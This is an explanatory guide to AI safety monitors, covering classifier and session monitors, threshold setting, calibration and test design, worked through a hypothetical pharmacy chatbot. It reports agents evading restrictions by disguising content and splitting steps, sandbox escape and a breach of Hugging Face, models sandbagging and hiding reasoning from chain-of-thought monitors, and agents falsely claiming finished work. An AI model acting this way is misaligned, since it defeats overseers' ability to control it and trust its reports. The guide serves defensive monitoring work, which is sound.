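| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

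Of every 1,000 harmless calls, the first stage flags 85 and the second stage clears all but 4 of those, or about 95% of the false alarms. The first stage catches 93.4% of the overeager actions, but the two stages together catch 83%, so the second stage wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions that reach it. It also wrongly clears about 4% of the synthetic leaks it receives.

The 11% is only five or six actions. The overall miss rate of 17% is nine of the 52, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it comes from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, and so leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The figures describe auto mode as of March 2026, before further studies that August and a stress test by outsiders.

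In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't help with these misses, since the classifier had already identified the commands as dangerous. The pharmacy could avoid some of them by having its agent ask "Which order?" before cancelling anything.

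A monitor's response to a false alarm should not ruin the user's work. If a session contains 200 checked actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process.

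If dangerous calls are rare, most denials will be false alarms even at this low rate. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, for example, about five of every six denials would be mistaken. Allowing retries makes this tolerable, but it also gives a misbehaving agent several attempts to find an action the classifier will allow.

Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission requests, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The 93% acceptance rate doesn't measure how people compare with the classifier, because most of the requests they accepted may have been harmless.

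### OpenAI's monitor of whole sessions

Auto mode has to decide before each action runs, whereas the monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents reads each session after it has ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the entire record: messages, tool calls, tool outputs and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes as it works. The monitor assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end, and people then review the suspicious cases.

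Over five months the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories, the complete records of agents' steps. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from deliberate red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. These low counts could mean that serious misbehaviour was rare or that the monitor missed much of it. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but those cases were probably easier than average to detect, because employees can report only what they notice.

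In one flagged session, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways round the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that none looked obviously wrong, before switching to a permitted approach. A monitor that judged each step separately might have passed them all, which is why it helps to read the whole record. OpenAI then found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. After it changed them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

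A check run after a session can't stop anything that happens during it, which matters more when sessions last for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this, and the company paused access to the model. It then added a monitor that follows the agent's trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user gets an alert and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and an agent may behave differently in a replay.

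In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* notes that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in those evaluations. Even an accurate detector cannot catch anything in traffic it does not read. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

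That August, OpenAI described a broader system that runs activation probes on every token the model generates and passes doubtful cases to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches. Anthropic estimated about 1% for the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but that system checks conversations for forbidden content and doesn't investigate what agents have done.

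OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the four automated layers the system had by the end of October: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes don't run when employees internally use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer reads these sessions at the end of each turn and whenever Codex summarises its earlier work to free up space. If the reviewer flags something, the investigative agent can reconstruct the sequence of events and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. This catches problems sooner than the March check did, but Codex may still have taken several actions before the reviewer reads them.

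OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of this result. OpenAI had also strengthened the system after the incident, so the replay tests it on a case its developers already knew about. A real incident in September is better evidence, although a single detection can't establish a miss rate. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under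 way.

### Whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning

OpenAI's monitors read the agent's chain of thought, but Anthropic's auto mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its own actions because the agent might produce a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Most of the classifier's known misses involve mistakes about consent, so such a claim could make its most common error more likely.

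Anthropic also removes tool outputs from the classifier's input, because hostile instructions usually enter through them. For example, a file might contain instructions to send the user's passwords to a web address. The classifier never receives the file, but it receives the agent's command to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. A separate probe scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

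This deprives the classifier of some useful information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic tested other inputs on its set of overeager actions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier perform worse. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

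Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal what an action is for. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, could effectively flag reward hacking in the chain of thought of a more advanced model. In one of the incidents OpenAI described in July 2026, an agent disguised a credential and stated in its reasoning that the purpose was to get it past a security scanner. Without that statement, the code might have looked like ordinary text processing.

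Anthropic regards blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Blocking actions that break a rule can stop a model even if it hides its intentions. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can catch harmless-looking actions with a harmful stated purpose. A developer could run both and withhold the reasoning from the component that grants permission.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is useful only while models write down what they intend. OpenAI warned in 2025 that if developers apply strong supervision directly to the chain of thought, models can learn to hide their intent and still misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors,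 the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes did the same with sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of the model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

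OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Both findings can be true, because one concerns the base rate of misbehaviour and the other the miss rate. The share of all actions that are harmful and undetected is

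base rate × miss rate

so if misbehaviour becomes half as common but the miss rate doubles, the same amount gets through. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good news if the monitor was equally good at detecting misbehaviour in both models. If it depended on reasoning that Astra is less likely to write down, part of the drop could be an increase in misses.

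OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. According to the card, both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Agents that claim to have finished

An agent may tell a customer "your order has been cancelled" when it has cancelled nothing. A monitor that checks each action has nothing to block, because the agent never took the action it claimed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and studies it in simulated customer-service tasks, where a database records whether the agent did what the customer wanted. Of 9,876 trajectories, 1,730 ended in failure, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success. False success made up 45% of failures in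 airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. Because only one domain allowed such checks, the study can't show that they caused the difference.

Advani compared two ways of finding false successes: a simple detector that feeds counts of words and word pairs into a set of decision trees, and a model judge. Of the many combinations of model and prompt tried for the judge, the best was Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the trajectory without its closing message. When each method flagged 10% of trajectories, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were wrong, so Advani recommends using it to choose cases for human review, not to act alone. The detector takes about a millisecond per trajectory, compared with four seconds for the judge.

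The difference between 72% and 13% exaggerates the detector's advantage, because the two methods did not face the same mix of cases. The base rate in each test follows from the reported figures:

base rate = flag rate × precision / recall

For the detector, this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge, whose precision was 58%, it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. When 45% of cases are false successes, flagging 10% of cases can find at most 22% of the false successes. The judge was still poor, since flagging at random would have found 10%.

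AUROC allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The judge scored 0.64, and the detector scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. However, the 72% looks too high for a detector with an AUROC of 0.83. If the scores follow roughly normal distributions, 72% fits an AUROC of about 0.94, which the detector scored when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing. The pharmacy should therefore expect the detector to find fewer than 72% on new kinds of request. When Advani trained the detector on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, and then did the reverse, the average AUROC fell to 0.67.

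The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of success. They rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep an agent's own account away from the classifier, but removing the agent's text didn't solve the problem here. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.61 when given just the customer's requests and the tool outputs, and only 0.63 when given the conversation and the full task specification.

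The detector relies on surface wording too. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. OpenAI now tests directly whether its models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from completing a task, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claim with the actual state of the system. At the pharmacy, a short program can look up the order when the agent reports a cancellation and hold the message back if the order is still open. The program would catch every false claim of this kind, however the agent worded it. It would miss cases where the agent cancelled the wrong order, because detecting those requires knowing which order the customer meant.

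## Setting the threshold and deciding what follows a flag

Most detectors return a score, so the pharmacy has to decide how high the score must be before the monitor flags an answer. A program that looks up an order needs no such threshold, because the order is either open or cancelled. The pharmacy also has to decide what the system should do after a flag. Both decisions depend heavily on how rare violations are.

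### A hundred violations in a million answers

Suppose the chatbot now writes one million answers a day, and 100 of them break the policy. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the violations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 acceptable answers, or about 1,000. Its precision is therefore

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. If the developers halve the false positive rate to 0.05%, the monitor raises about 500 false alarms a day, and precision rises to 90 / 590, or 15%. Raising recall to 100% instead would increase precision only to 100 / 1,100, or 9%. For half of the flags to be right at 90% recall, the monitor could raise only 90 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of 0.009%.

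The pharmacy can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more violations. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. At the bottom left of the curve, the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs to the top right, where the monitor flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve.

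False positive rates of 0.1% or less take up only the leftmost thousandth of the plot, so AUROC mostly reflects thresholds the pharmacy would never use. Suppose Detector A scores every violation above 99% of acceptable answers but below the other 1%, which are all leaflet quotations. Its AUROC is 0.99, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it catches no violations because everything it flags is a quotation. Detector B scores 60% of violations above every acceptable answer and can't distinguish the other 40% from acceptable answers at all. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but it catches 60% of violations at the same false positive rate.

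*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real case that resembles Detector A. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, an activation probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, raised them in about 19% and 20%.

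Part of the gap arises because the AUROC describes single attempts by the agent, whereas each case contained ten attempts and a false alarm on any of them counted against Gao's limit. A 5% chance of a false alarm per attempt would become 40% over ten independent attempts, so the limit per case requires a much higher threshold. Gao also considers the test too small, because the plan had called for at least 40 cases with a successful attack. On two other datasets, a monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 64% of them at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. A monitor for requests that the model would go on to refuse had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 72% at a threshold set for the same rate. Both monitors were useful, but their recall could not be calculated from the AUROC alone.

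### Fixing the false positive rate

The simplest way to set a threshold is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. The pharmacy can score 100,000 acceptable answers from ordinary traffic and choose the threshold that only 100 of them exceed, which gives a measured false positive rate of 0.1%. Anthropic compared its detectors similarly, by fixing the share of WildChat conversations that each one refused.

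When violations are this rare, unlabelled traffic is nearly good enough for estimating the false positive rate. In the example above, treating every flag as a false alarm would give an estimate of 0.109%, only slightly above the actual rate of 0.1%.

The sample has to be large enough for the limit. Suppose the pharmacy sets the threshold at the highest score among n acceptable answers. The true false positive rate exceeds a limit α only if all n answers happened to miss the highest-scoring share α of acceptable traffic, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the pharmacy needs

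n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Gao calculates that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires 59 independent examples. By the same formula, a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. These are minimums, and a threshold at the highest score may miss most violations. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent acceptable cases, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

### Minimising expected cost

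Fixing the rate at 0.1% leaves open why the pharmacy should choose 0.1% instead of 0.5%. A cost calculation can answer this. If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

expected cost per answer = b × (1 − R) × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × F × cost of a false alarm

The developers calculate this at every threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest result. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, puts the cost of an error that reaches a customer at $50 and the cost of a needless review at $0.42, which is about 30 seconds of an employee's time at $50 an hour. Both figures are assumptions. The table applies them to three hypothetical thresholds for the pharmacy, then repeats the calculation with a miss costing $1,000.

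| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost at $50 per miss | Daily cost at $1,000 per miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 75% | 0.02% | 25 | 200 | $1,334 | $25,084 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | $920 | $10,420 |
| Low | 96% | 0.5% | 4 | 5,000 | $2,300 | $6,100 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss does, which is very hard to estimate for bad medical advice. The pharmacy should at least check whether it would still choose the same threshold if its estimate were ten times higher or lower.

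In Munigety's own example, the monitor used internal features of GPT-2 small, an old, tiny model, as it completed artificial sentences about who gave something to whom. With an assumed error rate of 2%, the best threshold reduced the expected cost from $1,000 to $8.96 per 1,000 queries. That saving depends on a recall of 99% with almost no false alarms, which no detector of medical advice is likely to match. The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewing correct flags. At $0.42 each, these reviews would add about $8.30 and nearly double the remaining cost.

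### When a score is a probability

If the score were the true probability p that an answer breaks the policy, the costs would give the threshold directly. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the answer through exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which happens when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With Munigety's figures, this is 0.42 / 50.42, or about 0.8%, so a 30-second review is worthwhile even if more than 99 in 100 such answers are fine.

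Most detectors' scores can't be used this way without adjustment. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are violations. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides each logit by a constant fitted on labelled examples. If the constant is 4, a logit of 2.0 becomes 0.5, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.62. In Hu's tests, fitting one constant per model reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

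Temperature scaling didn't change any verdict in Hu's test, because dividing by a positive constant never moves a logit across zero or changes the order of the scores. It improves calibration without making the detector better at finding violations. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. About half of Hu's items were harmful, so a calibrated score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is a violation. In the pharmacy's traffic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999. If violations and acceptable answers otherwise resemble those in the test, the same score raises the odds to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%, well below the 0.8% at which a review pays for itself. An answer would need a score of about 0.99, calibrated on Hu's items, to reach that threshold.

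A model judge may give too few different scores for a threshold to be set precisely. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to rate how likely emails were to be phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. No threshold could separate emails with the same score, and temperature scaling didn't change the verdicts. Averaging three GPT-4o runs with some randomness raised the number of different scores to 105, which allowed many more possible thresholds.

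### Conformal risk control

A threshold that gives 0.1% false alarms on one sample may give more on the next. Conformal risk control adds a small correction for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that score an output repeatedly while the model is writing. Suppose the pharmacy has n acceptable answers for calibration, and a given threshold would flag k of them at any point. It chooses the lowest threshold for which

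(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest tolerable false positive rate. With 10,000 answers and a limit of 0.1%, it may allow 9 false alarms in the sample, not 10. With fewer than 999 answers, even a threshold with no false alarms fails the test.

The guarantee is that the false positive rate on new answers is at most ε when averaged over all the calibration samples the pharmacy might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold with a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of samples, such as 5%. This version sets a more cautious threshold and typically needs more data.

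Both versions assume that new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that they come from the same distribution and their order carries no information. Limiting false alarms also doesn't guarantee any particular recall. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a nominal 10% false positive rate when predicting whether AI agents would fail, and average recall ranged from 56% to 93% across four benchmarks. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained for one dataset caught nearly all harmful outputs, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% on another.

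The correction can make a real difference. Bista and colleagues compared an ordinary threshold, chosen on validation data, with a conformal one, both set for a 1% limit on false alarms in phishing detection.

| Detector | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Recall | Conformal threshold: false positives | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small language model | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
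| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, single run | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The GPT-4o threshold stayed within the limit on false alarms but caught only 56% of malicious emails, because moving it to the next available score would have exceeded the limit. Averaging three runs raised the share caught to 73%. The test used emails rather than chatbot answers, and most of the malicious ones were ordinary spam, but a judge that returns only a few different scores would cause the same problem at the pharmacy.

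When BERT's calibration emails came from one collection and the test emails from another, its false positive rate rose to 2.1%, more than twice the limit. Bista and colleagues give a general bound. If the calibration and test distributions differ by a total variation distance of d (the largest difference in probability they assign to any event), the rate can exceed the limit by up to d. A difference of one percentage point hardly matters when the limit is 10%, but it could raise the rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the pharmacy's daily false alarms from 1,000 to 11,000.

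### What a false alarm costs under each response

The response to a flag can range from a log entry to an account suspension, and the cost of a false alarm depends on that response. The table extends the earlier rule for p by multiplying the cost of a miss by the share of harm the response prevents. It keeps the earlier costs of $50 per miss and $0.42 per review. The other costs and the shares are invented to illustrate the calculation.

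| Response | What a false alarm does | Assumed cost | Harm prevented | Flag if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a warning | Makes the customer doubt a good answer | $0.02 | 30% | 0.13% |
| Retry with a new draft | Adds a few seconds | $0.05 | 80% | 0.12% |
| Rewrite | May remove useful detail | $0.20 | 80% | 0.5% |
| Send to a person | Uses a reviewer's time | $0.42 | 100% | 0.8% |
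| Block | Leaves the customer without an answer | $2 | 100% | 3.8% |
| Suspend the account | Shuts an innocent customer out | $200 | 100% | 80% |

Logging alone isn't in the table because it doesn't prevent immediate harm. Its false alarms only use storage and reduce privacy somewhat, so the pharmacy could log the top 1% of scores and use them to find violations that score below its other thresholds.

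False alarms do less harm when the customer can recover from the response, which justifies a lower threshold and higher recall. A retry takes a few seconds, for instance, and mistaken denials are tolerable in auto mode because the agent can usually find another approach. If the pharmacy suspended accounts at the threshold in the central example, it would wrongly suspend up to 1,000 customers a day to catch 90 violations. It would do better to require several confirmed violations and a human decision before suspending an account, and to offer an appeal.

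A monitor can use several thresholds, each with its own response. Bista and colleagues rank each email against a set of legitimate ones. If no more than 10% of the legitimate emails look as suspicious, the email goes to an analyst. At 1% it goes to a specialist, and at 0.5% the system blocks it automatically but reversibly. Applied to a million answers a day, these limits could send almost 100,000 acceptable answers to people and block another 5,000. The pharmacy could copy the structure but would need much stricter limits.

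### Warnings that disrupt a model

Some systems respond to a flag by telling the model that it may have made a mistake. A correct warning can lead the model to repair an error, but a false one can make it abandon sound reasoning. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) measured both effects in four small open-weight models solving maths problems. Theron instructed each model to re-examine its work if a confidence rating was below 50%, then inserted a rating of either 10% or 95% after a chosen step.

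Let G be the gain in correct final answers when the low rating follows a wrong step, and L the loss when it follows a sound one. Warnings help on balance only if the monitor's precision exceeds

L / (G + L)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the low rating raised correct answers by 15.9 percentage points after wrong steps and reduced them by 22.8 points after sound ones. The break-even precision was therefore 59%. At a precision of 50%, 100 warnings would repair about 8 answers and spoil about 11. The break-even precision was 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 81% for Mistral-7B. It was lowest for Phi-4, at 20.5%, but that estimate is uncertain because the model's loss after sound steps was not statistically significant.

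The pharmacy's monitor has a precision of 8%, below all four figures. Maths problems differ from medical advice, and Theron placed each warning exactly at the first wrong step, which a real monitor often couldn't do. Still, the pharmacy has good reason to discard a flagged draft and generate another without telling the model that the first was wrong. If the flag was a false alarm, the new draft still has its usual chance of being acceptable.

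### How many reviewers the flags require

If every flag goes to a person, the staffing calculation is

reviewers = flags per day × minutes per case / working minutes per reviewer

If each case takes three minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, the pharmacy needs ten reviewers on duty to handle its 1,090 daily flags (1,090 × 3 / 360 ≈ 9.1). Halving the false positive rate would reduce the flags to 590 and the reviewers needed to five. At Munigety's 30 seconds per case, two reviewers could handle all 1,090 flags, but 30 seconds may not be enough to read a conversation and check a leaflet.

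A pharmacy with only three reviewers can check 360 cases a day, so it has to choose the 360 with the highest scores, and its staffing in effect sets the threshold. With Advani's detector of false success, extra reviews quickly become less productive. Flagging 5%, 10% and 20% of trajectories gave recall of 51%, 72% and 89%, with precision of 72%, 50% and 31%. In every 1,000 trajectories, the first 50 reviews would therefore find 36 false successes, the next 50 would find 14, and the next 100 would find 12. About 7% of those trajectories were false successes. The pharmacy's reviewers should expect far fewer finds, because only one answer in 10,000 is a violation.

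Reviewers can also check the cases a detector is least certain about. Hu found that this lowered the error rate among the remaining automated decisions for every model, but by very different amounts, because some models were often confident when they were wrong. At a million cases a day, however, sending even the least certain 1% to people would mean 10,000 daily reviews.

These calculations assume that a reviewer is as careful with the last case as with the first. At the pharmacy, someone who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 92% of the time. Claude Code's users drifted toward approving their agents' permission requests without reading them, although they were programmers supervising their own agents, not people employed to review flags.

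If the pharmacy's reviewers wrongly cleared one in five of the real violations flagged to them, the recall of the whole process would fall from 90% to 72%, even though the detector's recall would not change. The pharmacy can measure the reviewers' error rate by adding a few known violations to the queue each day and counting how many they clear, separately for the start and end of each shift.

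## Testing a monitor before relying on it

The pharmacy's cost and staffing calculations assumed a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. To find out what the monitor really achieves, the developers have to run it on cases whose correct labels they know. They should plan this test before they see any results, starting with the claim they want to support. Theirs might read:

"At a threshold of 0.80, this version of the monitor flags at least 95% of drafts that break Clauses 1 to 3 and fewer than 0.05% of acceptable drafts, in English conversations with the current chatbot."

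The pharmacy needs to run a new test if it changes the threshold, the monitor, the language or the chatbot. The claim covers every draft that customers can receive, including any that never reach the monitor. For example, if the software sends order confirmations by a route that bypasses the monitor, bad medical advice in a confirmation counts as a miss.

### Collecting violations and hard negatives

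A random sample of real traffic is a good source of acceptable answers, but it contains too few violations. With 100 violations in a million answers, somebody would have to read about 590,000 answers to find 59. The pharmacy therefore has to get its violations from complaints, drafts its pharmacists write, and people it asks to coax bad advice out of the chatbot. Any of these sources can make the test misleading. For example, customers complain only about advice they recognise as bad, so a test built from complaints would leave out subtler errors. The developers should record where each violation came from and report recall separately for each source.

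They should also report false alarms on hard negatives separately from false alarms on ordinary traffic. For their tests of cyberattack detectors, Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The researchers also generated long conversations that seem to build towards a malicious request but never reach one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of short hard negatives. The researchers' chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. The judge therefore looks better on ordinary prompts and worse on hard ones, and a combined false-alarm rate would depend mainly on how many of each the researchers had collected.

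At the pharmacy, the hard negatives are mostly leaflet quotations. The 0.05% limit applies to ordinary traffic, where these quotations appear at their natural rate. The developers can set a looser limit for a test set that contains only leaflet quotations.

### Keeping the test data out of the design

Developers who adjust a monitor until it does well on a set of cases can no longer use those cases to measure it. Suppose they try 20 wordings of a judge's prompt on 100 violations, and every wording has a true recall of 80%. If the wordings make independent errors, the best one will typically catch 87 or 88 of the 100 by luck. In practice, different wordings make many of the same errors, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

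The usual remedy is to divide the cases into three sets: one for training the detector, one for choosing its design and threshold, and one reserved for the final test. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their three sets and also used different kinds of prompts in them. They chose thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding and then tested on coding prompts, so a threshold that suited only the first kind would have done badly. The pharmacy should at least keep all the drafts from one conversation in the same set, and do the same with all the paraphrases of one synthetic example. Otherwise the detector may recognise a test case from its near-copy in the training data.

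A developer who buys a detector or uses a general model as a judge has less control, because the model may already have trained on the test. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges partly with questions from public collections, some of them several years old. For one group of cases, it also takes the answers from a public collection, along with people's judgments about which answer was better. A model that had trained on those judgments could do well on these cases without being a good monitor, though this doesn't show that any model did. The pharmacy can check for this by writing new cases after the model's release and comparing the model's performance on old and new cases of similar difficulty.

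### How many cases a test needs

The formula for the smallest sample that can set a threshold also gives the smallest that can test one. If the monitor raises no false alarms, supporting a false positive rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence takes this many acceptable answers:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995 ≈ 5,990

For a miss rate below 5%, the formula gives a sample of 59 violations, all of which the monitor must catch. Zero misses in n violations support a miss rate below about 3/n. If the monitor misses any, the test needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

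| Errors in the test | Acceptable answers needed for a false positive rate below 0.05% | Violations needed for a recall above 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5,990 | 59 |
| 1 | About 9,500 | 93 |
| 4 | About 18,300 | 181 |

A test that uses the smallest sample often rejects a good monitor. A monitor with a true recall of 98% comfortably meets the pharmacy's claim, but it has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 violations (0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30). If the developers collect 181 violations and allow up to four misses, its chance of passing rises to about 70%. They have to choose the sample size and the number of allowed misses in advance. If they start with 59, see a miss and then keep adding cases until the monitor passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

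To test the monitor on 18,300 acceptable answers, the developers can run it on that many random answers from real traffic and have the pharmacists read only the ones it flags, since fewer than two of the 18,300 are likely to be violations. The 181 violations will take far more work, because a pharmacist has to confirm each one.

Published tests are often smaller. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) measured false alarms by AI code reviewers on 35 correct patches (small changes to a program). Even a reviewer that accepted all 35 could have a false alarm rate of up to 8%. The researchers also repeated some reviews 20 times to see whether the verdict changed, but 20 runs could show at best that it changed less than about 16% of the time. They acknowledge both limits and that some of their grading relied on models from the same family as the reviewers.

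Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for auto mode, presumably from nine misses in 52 overeager actions. The exact 95% interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%, so on these 52 cases alone, the classifier might miss one overeager action in 12 or nearly one in three. If the true miss rate were 8.2%, nine or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30.3%, nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

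The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, so it would be just as wide if someone had chosen all 52 items because they were easy.

### Testing under expected distribution shifts

The pharmacy's developers can predict some of the ways traffic will change. Customers will write in Polish, paste in whole leaflets, or continue a conversation from the week before. Each condition needs its own test set, because a serious failure in one can barely affect the overall figure. If a test contains 950 English violations and 50 Polish ones, a monitor that catches all the English ones but only half the Polish ones has an overall recall of 97.5%.

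*AutoMonitor-Bench* covers three kinds of violation. It contains 1,505 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable responses to the same task, so a judge can't score well by simply flagging alarming topics. The first category is plain safety violations, such as insecure code. The second is sycophancy and bias, in which a hint in the question leads a model to a wrong answer it would not otherwise have given. The third is specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is marked.

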